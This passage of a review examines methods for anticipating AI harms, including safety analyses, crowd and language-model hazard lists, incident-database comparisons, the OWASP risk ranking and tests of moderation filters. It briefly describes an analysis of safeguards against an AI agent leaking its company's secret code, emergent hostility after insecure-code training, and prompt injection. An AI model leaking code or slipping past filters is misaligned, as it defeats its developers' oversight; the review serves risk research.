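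With STPA, they found many of the same problems, plus some that arose between teams. The staff responsible for ethics might set the filtering requirements too late for the product team to meet them. In one possible arrangement, the product team never saw results from the filter that checked finished images, so it could not tell that its changes to the model were causing trouble. FMEA had missed these problems because its table covered what the filters and the model did, but not communication between teams.

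Nobody checked either list against later harm. Rismani and colleagues compared their findings with published research and press coverage, and acknowledge that full validation is hard when the predicted failures have not happened. That comparison can only confirm failures that people already know about, so it could not test the new entries, which the team valued most.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) later adapted STPA to AI more thoroughly in *From Silos to Systems*. They tried it on a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, another that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They turned what they learned into guidelines called PHASE.

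The sepsis warning shows why the diagram of control matters. If a hospital requires its doctors to act on the warning, the software in effect controls the doctor, even though its official role is only to advise. Under the guidelines, analysts should therefore allow for a component whose role changes with the rules around it. A proposal that promises "a human in the loop" needs to explain what happens when that person disagrees with the software.

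PHASE also adds a kind of loss scenario that analysts of ordinary machines seldom need to consider, in which a system's abilities change after its safeguards are in place. In the message-sorting example, the language model's supplier might replace it with a newer version that handles slang differently. The old threshold would stay in force, although nobody had tested it on the new model. The doctors can prepare for this before anyone trains a model by stating in the proposal that every update requires a new test.

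The people who built these systems told Rismani and colleagues that they could see and control little of what a model had learned, so the guidelines concentrate on how people develop and use the model. This makes STPA well suited to integration harm but poorly suited to unexpected behavior from the model itself, such as the hostility that appeared after researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code. For the three case studies, the lead researcher checked the hazards against published research and with experts, but not against later incidents. Developers were still working on the sepsis and insulin systems, so hospitals' records could eventually provide that check.

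The 2025 application to frontier AI analyzed an AI company's safeguards against one of its own agents leaking secret code. It found causes that a less structured analysis might miss, such as staff delaying the agent's shutdown because they are under pressure to finish their research. This was a demonstration on an imagined deployment, so there was no later harm to compare with the findings.

Cost deters many developers from using either method, and language models can reduce it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help with an STPA of a chatbot that recommends walking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with a stake in the chatbot and 145 losses those groups might suffer. From these, GPT-4o produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and the researchers used it to merge the hazards into 50.

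Some of the 50 hazards are useful. One is that the chatbot might recommend a trail in dangerous conditions, which could kill someone. Another, the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring the system's performance, is a missing safeguard rather than a way of hurting someone. Hong and colleagues present the example as an illustration of what developers could anticipate, not as a test of accuracy. They designed safeguards for three of the hazards, which concerned personalization, the dashboard and users' control over their data, and left the dangerous trail recommendations for later.

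## Experiments in which people and language models list harms in advance

A language model or a volunteer with no safety training can draft a hazard list for a proposed system in minutes. Since 2023, researchers have run several experiments to test the quality of such lists. In most of them, people or models read a short description of a system and said what could go wrong. The task is realistic because a funder has only about a paragraph of text at the proposal stage. But the researchers mostly assessed whether the lists were varied and believable, and did not check whether the harms happened.

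### A grid of stakeholders and errors

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, built a tool around the ethical matrix, a grid that ethicists first used to think about biotechnology in food production. Each row is a group with a stake in the system, and each column is a way the system can misbehave. For software that screens job applicants, part of the grid might look like this (some of the entries come from the paper and others are invented):

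| Stakeholder | Rejects a qualified applicant | Passes an unqualified applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Loses a job and the income from it | Gets the job, is soon dismissed and struggles to get unemployment benefits back |
| Company | Misses a good employee | Pays someone who can't do the work |
| Hiring manager | Spends longer filling the post | Looks incompetent if it keeps happening |
| Applicant's family | Goes without the extra money | Copes with a sudden dismissal |

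The tool builds a grid in which GPT-3, an early language model, suggests the rows and the user chooses the columns. For each cell, the tool writes a scenario that stops mid-sentence, for the reader to finish. For example, the reader imagines being an applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, then completes the words "you may be harmed because". The grid makes people consider both false alarms and missed cases, as well as people harmed by the software who never use it. One expert who tried the tool said that, for software that monitors workplace messages, false alarms were easier to think about than missed cases.

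Buçinca and colleagues applied the grid to hiring, loans, disease diagnosis, content moderation and the monitoring of workplace messages. They had 98 paid online workers and GPT-3 complete the scenarios, collecting three answers from each source for every cell. The researchers judged only 7% of the 4,113 answers meaningless, but to pass, an answer only had to make sense, describe a harm and suit the scenario. Before this check, they had also rejected about 40% of the workers' responses as careless or spam and asked for new ones.

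To measure variety, Buçinca and colleagues sorted the harms into more than 50 types and counted how many types came up for each stakeholder. For workplace messages, the workers' answers covered an average of 13.7 types per stakeholder, GPT-3's covered 14.1, and the two sets combined covered 19.2. They concluded that people and models together produce a more varied list than either alone. But the combined list had six answers per cell and the others had three, so six answers from the workers alone might have covered just as many types.

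The wording of the scenarios also affected the answers. When a scenario mentioned financial trouble, people and GPT-3 listed more harms involving money and opportunities. A team can therefore word a scenario to explore a particular worry, but the number of harms listed in a category is poor evidence of how likely that kind of harm is.

Finally, nine specialists in responsible AI brainstormed harms for a scenario and then looked at the tool's list. All nine found sensible harms they thought they would have missed. One, for example, had forgotten the stress on content moderators. This suggests the grid can help even experts find harms they would overlook, but the finding relies on their guesses about what they would have thought of with more time.

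*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) kept the grid but used five kinds of bias as its columns, such as training data that leave out part of the population. After a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm, 251 students at two European universities each read two scenarios about diagnosis or hiring software and picked up to two harms per scenario from a fixed list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

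Participants mostly expected damage to health for patients and lost opportunities for job applicants, which is sensible but unsurprising. The researchers then tested whether the type of bias affected which harms people chose. They ran this test for eight groups, such as patients and the developers of hiring software. The effect was statistically significant for only one group at the usual 5% level, and for four more at the 10% level the researchers used.

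Within those five groups, Tantalaki and colleagues highlighted 23 of 205 possible pairings of a bias with a harm. Chance alone would produce about ten. The third-strongest pairing linked unrepresentative training data to "technology-facilitated violence" suffered by the developer of hiring software, and rested on about two of 17 answers. The researchers acknowledge that some people chose this harm when the scenario involved no violence, and they describe their results as perceptions. The task was also easier than a real forecast because participants were given the fault and a list of harms, while a project team has to think of both.

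### News coverage as an answer key

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) compared models' predictions with harms that journalists had written about. The researchers collected 91,930 articles about AI that 266 outlets in 30 countries published between January 2020 and June 2023. A language model identified 17,590 articles that mentioned harm, summarized the harms, and wrote a separate description of each system that left them out. The researchers used software to group the harms into ten categories.

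They then gave four models 514 of the descriptions and asked for one harm each time. GPT-4 and a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, worked from instructions alone. The researchers had first trained the other two, GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, on thousands of harms from the news. The table gives the share of harms in six of the ten categories:

| Category | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|
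| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 9.9% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2% | 0% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 named no harms in two of the ten categories, while both models trained on the news covered all ten. Allaham and Diakopoulos see this as a possible bias in leading models. The evidence is weak because those two categories contained only about 16 of the 514 harms from the news, and GPT-4 was asked for only one harm per system. A project team would ask for twenty, but a model that can name only one will tend to choose an obvious harm, such as lost jobs.

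The models trained on the news may also have had an advantage. The researchers paired each description with each harm from the same article, then split the pairs at random into training and test sets. Unless they kept all of an article's pairs in the same set, a model could have been trained on one harm from an article and tested on another.

The ratings of individual harms show that plausibility proves little. The researchers rated 99% of the harms GPT-4 listed "very plausible", but they thought 79% needed more explanation. A vague warning is easy to believe because it claims so little. The researchers rated none of the four models' harms implausible. They rated even a warning that people might misuse Neuralink's brain implants for mind control "somewhat plausible".

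News coverage is at least a standard that the forecaster didn't write. But many of the articles speculated about the future, so a model could match them perfectly by listing the harms that journalists feared. The coverage also omitted some harms that researchers discuss, such as alienation and loss of agency.

### Past incidents as prompts

Other tools show people harms that have already happened. *Farsight*, which Zijie Wang and colleagues published in 2024, works alongside the software in which people write prompts for a new AI application. According to Tang and colleagues, it finds reports of past incidents whose text resembles the prompt. It also generates possible uses, stakeholders and harms, which the user can edit. In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, Wang and colleagues found that participants were better at identifying a prompt's possible harms without help after they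 had used the tool. The harms they identified were still hypothetical, but this skill is more useful than a long list of harms because people can apply it to their next project.

Matching incidents to a product by text can return irrelevant ones. When Tang and colleagues used this method to find incidents relevant to Selzy, an email marketing tool, it returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous physical challenge. Their own system, RiskLens, also compares features such as the technology and the field of use. It returned a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, which is a much better warning for a company that sends bulk email.

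To train RiskLens, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the relevance of 50,000 pairings of a product with an incident. For each of 50 new products, they then compared RiskLens's top five incidents with the top five from text matching. RiskLens won 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). But GPT-4o was also the judge, so RiskLens had been trained on ratings from the same model that evaluated it. One of the researchers judged 50 comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This is some reassurance that the incidents were relevant, but a relevant incident may never happen with the new product.

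Tang and colleagues also tried the system on products that appeared after its training data ended in October 2024. It won 128 of 150 comparisons, or 85.3%. GPT-4o was still judging relevance, and nobody checked what happened to the 150 products, so the comparisons didn't test whether the system's forecasts were accurate. After the researchers added the 13 features that users had suggested, the system won 91.4% of comparisons. They had also rewritten the judge's instructions to reflect the users' concerns, so this figure doesn't show how much the new features helped.

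In the user study, 21 graduate students and researchers sketched a plan for assessing a product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the plan. On average, they rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, including completeness and confidence. One participant said that the incidents had made a "gut feeling" more defensible. However, most people who spend an hour or more on a problem will prefer their second attempt. The study had no control group, such as one given the same amount of time and an ordinary search engine, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tool.

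Both tools work best for harms that others know about but a team would miss. They help much less with harms that have never happened, and a team that sees five past incidents may stop looking for other harms.

### Whether the system can do the job

In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) start by comparing how well a system must work to be useful and safe with how well it is likely to work. For example, a voicemail transcript can be useful with several wrong words, but a court transcript can't. They studied 774 cases (261 cases of harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies) and drew seven charts from them.

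Each chart is a three-by-three grid on which a team places its idea. The three main charts cover whether the system will work well enough to be useful, whether it will work worse for some groups, and how much damage its errors will do. The other four cover questions that help the team fill in the main ones, such as whether the data are good enough and how easily somebody could spot and correct a mistake.

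Saxena and colleagues tried the charts on two systems from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates how likely a child is to enter foster care, to help staff decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment. Hello Baby uses similar records to find families with newborns who might want extra support. The records are incomplete, so neither system is likely to be very accurate. Moderate accuracy is enough for Hello Baby, because a family may get an offer it doesn't need, and families the system overlooks can still use services open to everyone. It isn't enough for the screening tool, because an error could contribute to separating a family or leaving a child in danger.

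This is more useful to a funder than a list of 100 harms, because it suggests a safer project that uses much the same data. A team can also place its idea on the charts before it has a model. Saxena and colleagues concluded that the screening tool's problem could have been identified before anyone built the tool. But they applied the charts themselves, to three pairs of systems, and already knew that one system in each pair had drawn serious criticism. The jurors in the drawbridge experiment also had the advantage of hindsight. A fair test would have people who don't know the outcomes place the systems on the charts using only the original proposals.

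A team's estimate of what AI can do may also go out of date quickly. One of the failures was a bot that wrote articles for the website Gizmodo, including a list of *Star Wars* films and shows in chronological order. Saxena and colleagues wrote that language models were incapable of the common-sense understanding of time this requires. Current models can easily put the films in order. The charts also leave out deliberate misuse, so a system that looks safe on all seven could still be very useful to a criminal.

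### Why plausibility is a poor substitute for accuracy

None of these researchers tracked a new system in use to see which predicted harms occurred, so none of the studies reports recall or precision. An AI product's faults, unlike those of the vending machine that Stanton and Baber studied, may take years to appear, and a research grant may end before then.

Variety and plausibility are easier to measure, but they can mislead. Adding unlikely harms makes a list more varied. Familiar warnings get higher plausibility ratings, while some real hazards sound far-fetched at first. The hostility that Betley and colleagues produced by training models on insecure code surprised even specialists, so a plausibility check might well have removed a correct prediction of it.

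### When the model has already read the answer

Researchers can quickly test a language model's forecasts on old projects whose outcomes are known, but the model's training data may include those outcomes. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and users got it to post racist abuse within a day. If a researcher describes Tay to a current model without naming it and asks what could go wrong, the model will probably answer that users could teach the chatbot to be abusive. Its training data almost certainly includes many accounts of Tay, so this answer is weak evidence of what it would have predicted in 2015.

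Researchers call this problem data leakage, and it affects any comparison between a model's predictions and events that predate the end of its training data. The articles that Allaham and Diakopoulos used were public before their tests, so GPT-4 may have been trained on some of them, and the researchers did not check for this. Removing names doesn't help much, because a model can often identify the case from the details. People who work on chatbots have the same problem, because they can't set aside what they know about Tay.

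A language model's knowledge of past incidents is a problem only when the model is tested on old projects. In a real forecast for a new chatbot, a model can legitimately use what it knows about Tay, as a well-read engineer would. A high score on old projects may therefore show that a model is good at recalling known failures, which is useful to a team that doesn't know the field, but it doesn't show that the model can foresee a new kind of failure.

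A better test uses projects whose harms came to light after the model's training cutoff, with web search turned off. Suppose a model lists 80% of the harms that came to light before the cutoff and 45% of those that came to light after it. The second figure is the better estimate of its foresight. The gap may overstate the effect of leakage, because newer systems may also fail in less familiar ways.

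### The cost of a long list

The AHA! experiment produced 4,113 answers, or about 820 per scenario. At one minute each, a reviewer would need nearly 14 hours to read the answers for a single system. The specialists could finish their main scenario in 30 to 35 minutes, including brainstorming, because the researchers had already grouped the harms under headings. A project team would have to group them itself or trust a model to do it.

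One specialist worried that the real work might become filtering the list for harms that a team could act on. Another wanted severity ratings, because product teams can't fix everything, while a third asked whose values those ratings would reflect. Buçinca and colleagues were wary of automating such choices. Their caution is reasonable, but a team with 800 entries has to set priorities, and if it doesn't do so openly, it will probably deal with whatever is at the top of the list.

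One specialist saw length as an advantage and imagined using a list of 700 legal problems to persuade an executive to pay for more lawyers. This might work once, but if hardly any of the problems occur, the executive will have good reason to ignore the next list, even if it is right.

A model's list can also replace a team's own thinking. Some of the specialists feared that teams would copy the entries into an impact assessment without considering them, and Buçinca and colleagues recommend using the tool mainly as a second check. A funder could enforce this by showing a team the model's list only after the team has submitted its own. The funder would then also have a record of which harms appeared on only one list.

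### A sealed test

A group of funders could test which method foresees harm best by collecting several forecasts for each of, say, 400 new proposals, sealing them, and scoring them years later. For each proposal, they would get one list of harms from the project team, one from outsiders using a grid like AHA!'s, and one from a language model. They would also need a standard list of common AI harms that stays the same for every project. If the standard list scores as well as the others, thinking about each project separately has not improved the forecasts.

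Every list would have the same maximum length, perhaps ten entries, so that nobody could win by writing more. Each entry would name a victim, a mechanism, a date and a probability. The funders would store and date the lists and record which model wrote each one. The model could not have read about the outcomes, because none of them would have happened yet.

Sealing the lists also helps with the problem that a good warning can prevent the harm it predicts. If the project team never sees the outsiders' and the model's lists, it can't change the project in response to them. But the team knows its own list and may fix what is on it, so the funders would still need a record of design changes.

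However, it would be wrong to leave a warning in a sealed file while people die. An independent reader would have to check the lists at the start and pass on any credible warning of death or serious injury. Those warnings would need separate scoring because the team could act on them, which would make the results harder to interpret for the most serious harms.

After five years, investigators who had not seen the forecasts would find out what harm each project had done. Judges would then match those harms to the entries without knowing who had written each entry. Someone would first have to rewrite all the entries in the same style, because judges can often recognize a language model's prose.

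Even 400 projects might be too few to show whether the model or the project teams predict harms better. If one in 20 projects causes exactly one serious harm, there will be 20 harms to score. Suppose the model predicts 12 of them and the teams predict 8, with 6 predicted by both. Then 6 were predicted only by the model and 2 only by the teams. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur about 29% of the time. The funders would therefore need to count minor harms and near misses too, or recruit several thousand projects.

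The language model would also be obsolete by the time the results arrived. The funders couldn't give the old proposals to a newer model, because it might have read about the outcomes. They could instead start a new group of proposals every year with the best model available and score the first year's harms early. This would favour forecasters who are better at spotting quick failures, such as a chatbot that insults customers in its first week, than slow ones.

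Researchers could start a smaller test now with data from Tang and colleagues, who have descriptions of 755 products from November 2024 to June 2026 and 1,688 incidents newly recorded in that period. They could give the descriptions to a model whose training data end before November 2024 and check its predictions against later reports about the same products. Most of the products are probably too obscure to have made the news, so the researchers would have to contact companies and users, which would cost far more than asking GPT-4o which of two incidents looks more relevant.

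## Lists of expected risks compared with incident records

A sealed test would take years, but several groups have already compared published lists of AI risks, written by developers, academics and security specialists, with the thousands of harms recorded in incident databases. The comparisons give some idea of which kinds of harm people neglect, but they are limited because the databases miss many incidents.

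### How harms reach the databases

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers, who mostly send in news articles, and on editors, who decide which articles describe an incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents and that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. The record therefore depends heavily on what those 123 people read. People also review the entries in AIAAIC, a similar collection.

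The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects articles from a news service and uses language models to sort them. It held 9,218 incidents, over six times as many, but some are duplicates. The monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so it can count a follow-up story a month later as a second incident. Some entries are articles about general trends rather than particular events.

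Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in an incident database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Small differences at each filter compound into a large bias. In an invented example, one kind of harm has a 70% chance of passing each of six filters, and another has a 40% chance. About 12% of the first kind reach the database (0.7^6), but only 0.4% of the second kind do (0.4^6). If both kinds were equally common, a researcher comparing the raw counts would think the first was about 29 times as common.

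A chatbot that says something shocking to an American user has a good chance of passing all six filters. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the problem.

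Slow harms are also less likely to appear in the databases, which mostly record single events. Publicity distorts trends in the records too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI increases reporting, while individual failures get less coverage as AI becomes routine. It says under-reporting is probably the larger effect.

### Counting the people exposed

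Even a complete count of harms wouldn't show whether a system had become more dangerous, because the number of users may have grown. Mengesha and colleagues tried to account for this by asking how often a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when an American user sought support.

The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were individual cases, and the others were safety tests and general reports. The researchers then made their own estimate from survey data, web traffic and figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT:

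| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, chatbots became safer per conversation, but the total number of bad responses rose by two thirds. A forecast of either trend would have been right, but the database entries alone would have supported only the forecast of more harm.

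The estimates are rough because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. The researchers calculated only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen. Failing to discourage self-harm is also a much broader category than the deaths and injuries that reach the news. Still, the difference between a dozen entries and millions of conversations is so large that even large errors would not eliminate it.

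### What developers and researchers warn about

The largest comparison uses model cards, the notes that developers publish with a model to describe its uses and limits. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. Nearly 53,000 cards still had the template's request to fill in the risks.

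A developer who makes a small change to someone else's model has good reason to repeat the original warnings. But a copied warning is not evidence that the developer thought about the new version, which may have different users and faults.

Removing duplicates left 2,672 cards. GPT-4o extracted the risks from them, and the researchers merged similar ones by hand into a catalogue of 2,863 risks. Some were vague, such as "makes mistakes", while others were specific enough for an engineer to test, such as a model having trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens.

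Rao and colleagues then compared the cards with two other sources. One was the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 frameworks by researchers and industry. The other was the AI Incident Database, which had 869 incidents in January 2025. For the cards, they counted all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including copies, so a popular warning carried more weight. In the table, the top row combines two of their categories:

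| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content, or technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 7% | 2% |

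Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44%) and technical failures (37%), which they can observe while building and testing a model. Both kinds of problem do occur, accounting for 27% and 24% of the incidents. Researchers put much more emphasis on privacy, overreliance and harm to society, which make up 37% of their list but only 14% of the incidents. Slow social harms tend to be missing from the database, so this gap doesn't show that the researchers were wrong. Rao and colleagues call the researchers' concerns forward-looking, which may be true but can't be confirmed from the database.

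Both groups gave too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which together account for 35% of the incidents but only 23% of the researchers' risks and 14% of the developers' mentions. The developers especially neglected malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of the incidents. In one case, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants to Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning Rao and colleagues cite from the developers' cards is that a video model "outputs realistic faces". A fair scoring rule wouldn't count this as a correct forecast, because it describes a feature of the model without naming a victim or a crime.

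It is easy to read too much into the percentages, because each column adds up to 100%. If a developer lists nine kinds of bias and one kind of fraud, fraud makes up only 10% of the list, even if the warning about it is excellent. The sources also cover different products, since many incidents involve ones that have no card on Hugging Face, such as a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. The comparison is good evidence that developers write little about misuse, but weaker evidence that they don't think about it.

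### Security experts and 6,639 incidents

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten most important risks for applications built on language models. For the 2026 edition, about 29 practitioners scored candidate risks on importance. Before the list came out in August 2026, two leaders of the project checked the practitioners' ranking of 20 candidates against 6,639 labelled incidents (Lambros and Wilson, 2026, *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*). Of these incidents, 342 came from AIAAIC and the rest came from public databases of software vulnerabilities.

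Three language models sorted the incidents into the 20 categories. Lambros and Wilson then adjusted the counts for the models' error rates, ranked the categories by how often they occurred, and measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa. This statistic removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two people agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose two people each label half of 100 risks "serious". If they labelled them at random, they would agree on about 50. If they agree on 60, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. Lambros and Wilson used a weighted version, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

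Kappa for the experts and the incidents was about 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The data are therefore compatible with no real agreement, but also with a moderate amount. The interval is wide partly because the incidents could be used to rank only 17 of the 20 risks. The two rankings differed most on these five:

| Risk | Experts' rank | Incident rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in text the model reads) | 1 | 12 |
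| Tampering with an agent's stored memory | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through the interface that connects a model to its tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Deliberate use of a model as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

As in the model cards, OWASP's experts ranked misinformation and deliberate abuse well below their place in the incident record. This is partly because they were ranking weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in software, and software that works perfectly can still produce a convincing deepfake.

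The final 2026 ranking gives the experts' vote a weight of 75% and the incidents 25%. Lambros and Wilson argue that the list is meant to express a consensus of practitioners, so the experts' vote should count for more. They also point out that the incident data include only what reaches public databases, and that new threats such as memory tampering are too recent to appear there. These are good reasons, especially the last, because waiting for incidents before listing a threat would mean warning people too late. They also cite the weak agreement between the vote and the incidents as a reason for caution about the incident data, but this is less convincing because it could equally mean that the experts were wrong.

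Experts' ranking of risks by importance need not match a ranking of incidents by frequency. A hospital should put giving a patient the wrong type of blood near the top of its list even if this happens once in ten years. Experts can also look wrong because people acted on their warnings and prevented the incidents. Lambros and Wilson suggest that reports of successful prompt injection are fairly rare because developers defend against it.

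The labels are another weak point. One of the two authors checked 1,200 incidents by hand and overruled the models' consensus on 553 of them. About 38% of the checked incidents belonged to none of the 20 categories. Misinformation's high rank depends largely on the AIAAIC cases, for which nobody had measured how often the models' labels were right. The widest disagreement in the study therefore depends on some of its poorest data. Relabelling those 342 cases would be a fairly small job for independent reviewers and could settle whether the gap is real.

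### People who never used the system

A list of expected risks can include the right type of harm but omit the people who suffer it. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) read reports of 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Two researchers recorded who suffered in each incident, what the harm was and what had gone wrong. If a report didn't say whether anyone had been harmed, they assumed the worst plausible outcome.

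Most of the incidents harmed people or groups who had not used the system, such as a woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake or a magazine that has to close its submissions page because it receives too many machine-written stories. Malicious use was the most common cause, contributing to 198 incidents (40%). Invented facts were the most common cause of harm to users, but contributed to only 56 incidents overall.

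An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, covering 639 incidents with all kinds of AI, had found the opposite. The harm fell mostly on the person using the system, and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues think generative AI explains the difference, since it makes impersonating others easy. That is plausible, but the methods also differed, as Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand.

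Research on children is consistent with Li and colleagues' results. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving minors and linked harm more often to misuse, poor oversight and the setting than to defects in the model. They treat this finding as provisional because their coders often disagreed about causes. In one case, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Any detector will make mistakes, but this mistake became dangerous because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded. A school could have spotted that gap in a written proposal, before anyone trained the detector.

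Li and colleagues attributed only six of 499 incidents to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. The true number could be higher, because incident reports are a poor source of evidence about foresight. A news report about a deepfake fraud, for example, describes what the criminal did but rarely includes what the model's developer had expected.

### Safety filters on real failures

Many teams plan to add a filter for harmful output. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether filters would have caught past failures. They reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved and the wording was public. They also wrote a corrected version of each conversation to measure how often the filters raised false alarms.

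Misinformation was the most common problem in RealHarm, accounting for more than a third of the cases. Faults in the model caused 76% of the failures and deliberate abuse only 15%. These results appear to contradict those of Li and colleagues, who also drew on the AI Incident Database, but the difference comes largely from which incidents each study included. RealHarm covers only text conversations that could hurt the company running the chatbot, mostly by damaging its reputation, so it leaves out the deepfakes that dominate the larger study. A team could use either collection to argue that its own list of risks had the right priorities.

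Le Jeune and colleagues tried ten moderation systems on the conversations. They also gave three general-purpose language models a written description of the hazards to look for. The table shows the three language models and five of the ten moderation systems, including the best and worst at catching failures:

| System | Failures caught, of 68 | False alarms, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
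| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| LangchainEval | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

LLM Guard caught the most failures of the ten moderation systems, but it also flagged half of the corrected conversations. Many filters look for abusive or dangerous language, so they cannot detect that a polite answer about a refund policy is false. Some also check each message separately and miss problems that build up over a conversation.

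The general-purpose models did much better, but their instructions listed ten types of hazard that the researchers had derived from these same failures. GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected conversations that it later had to recognize as safe. A team writing instructions for a new chatbot couldn't draw on that chatbot's failures, because they wouldn't have happened yet. Filters have probably improved since this test, but a team that relies on one should still state in its proposal which of the listed hazards the filter can detect.

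### Why the comparisons can't score a single team

All of these studies pool the work of many people, so they can't show whether a particular team foresaw the harm its own project did. Suppose ten teams warn only about fraud and ten warn only about bias, and their systems then cause ten cases of fraud and ten of bias. Each category makes up half of the warnings and half of the incidents, so the list matches the record perfectly. It would match even if all the fraud involved systems whose teams had warned only about bias, and all the bias involved systems whose teams had warned only about fraud. In that case, no team would have predicted the harm its own system caused.

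To measure foresight, a researcher has to link each incident to an earlier forecast for the same system. Allmendinger and colleagues partly did this by comparing each company's incidents with its own filings to investors. In 1,049 cases, the company hadn't disclosed the type of risk before the incident, and it did so by its next regular filing in only 99 of those cases. Companies may have learned from the other 950 without telling investors.

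The large comparisons also don't separate early warnings from late ones, even though naming a harm that has already been in the news takes much less foresight than naming a new one. Developers wrote most of the model cards after years of publicity about biased AI, and OWASP's experts were revising a list from the year before. Some lists did come early, such as OpenAI's 2020 account of how people might misuse GPT-3.

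Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, tested a tool that searches for published evidence that a risk applies to a proposed use of AI. They had a language model rewrite 200 past incidents as plans for systems that had not yet done any harm. The tool confirmed the correct risk for 196 of them. But it searched the current web, which includes research and news published after the incidents, so the test suffers from data leakage.

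One of the tool's four misses involved Zillow, a property company that shut down its house-buying business after its software mispriced homes. When the tool assessed a plan for software to predict house prices, it found studies reporting very accurate models and concluded that poor performance was not a relevant risk. The studies may have been right about the models they tested, but they were weak evidence about the risk to a company that would spend its own money based on the predictions. Like RiskLens, the tool will miss hazards that nobody has written about yet, as Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge.

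Model cards could support a better test, because Hugging Face keeps earlier versions of them. A researcher could take incidents that involved a known model, find the card as it stood the day before each incident, and check whether it named the harm and the mechanism. This would still measure what developers knew about a finished model. Testing forecasts from the proposal stage would require each team's first funding request, which few teams publish.

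## Forecasts of misuse and dangerous capabilities, scored

Since at least 2018, experts have published forecasts of how people would misuse AI and when it would gain dangerous abilities. These forecasts cover whole fields, so they can't show how well a single project team would have done. But most have dates, and many concern systems that did not exist when the forecasters wrote, so they test foresight better than most of the lists researchers have compared with incident records.

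### The 2018 list

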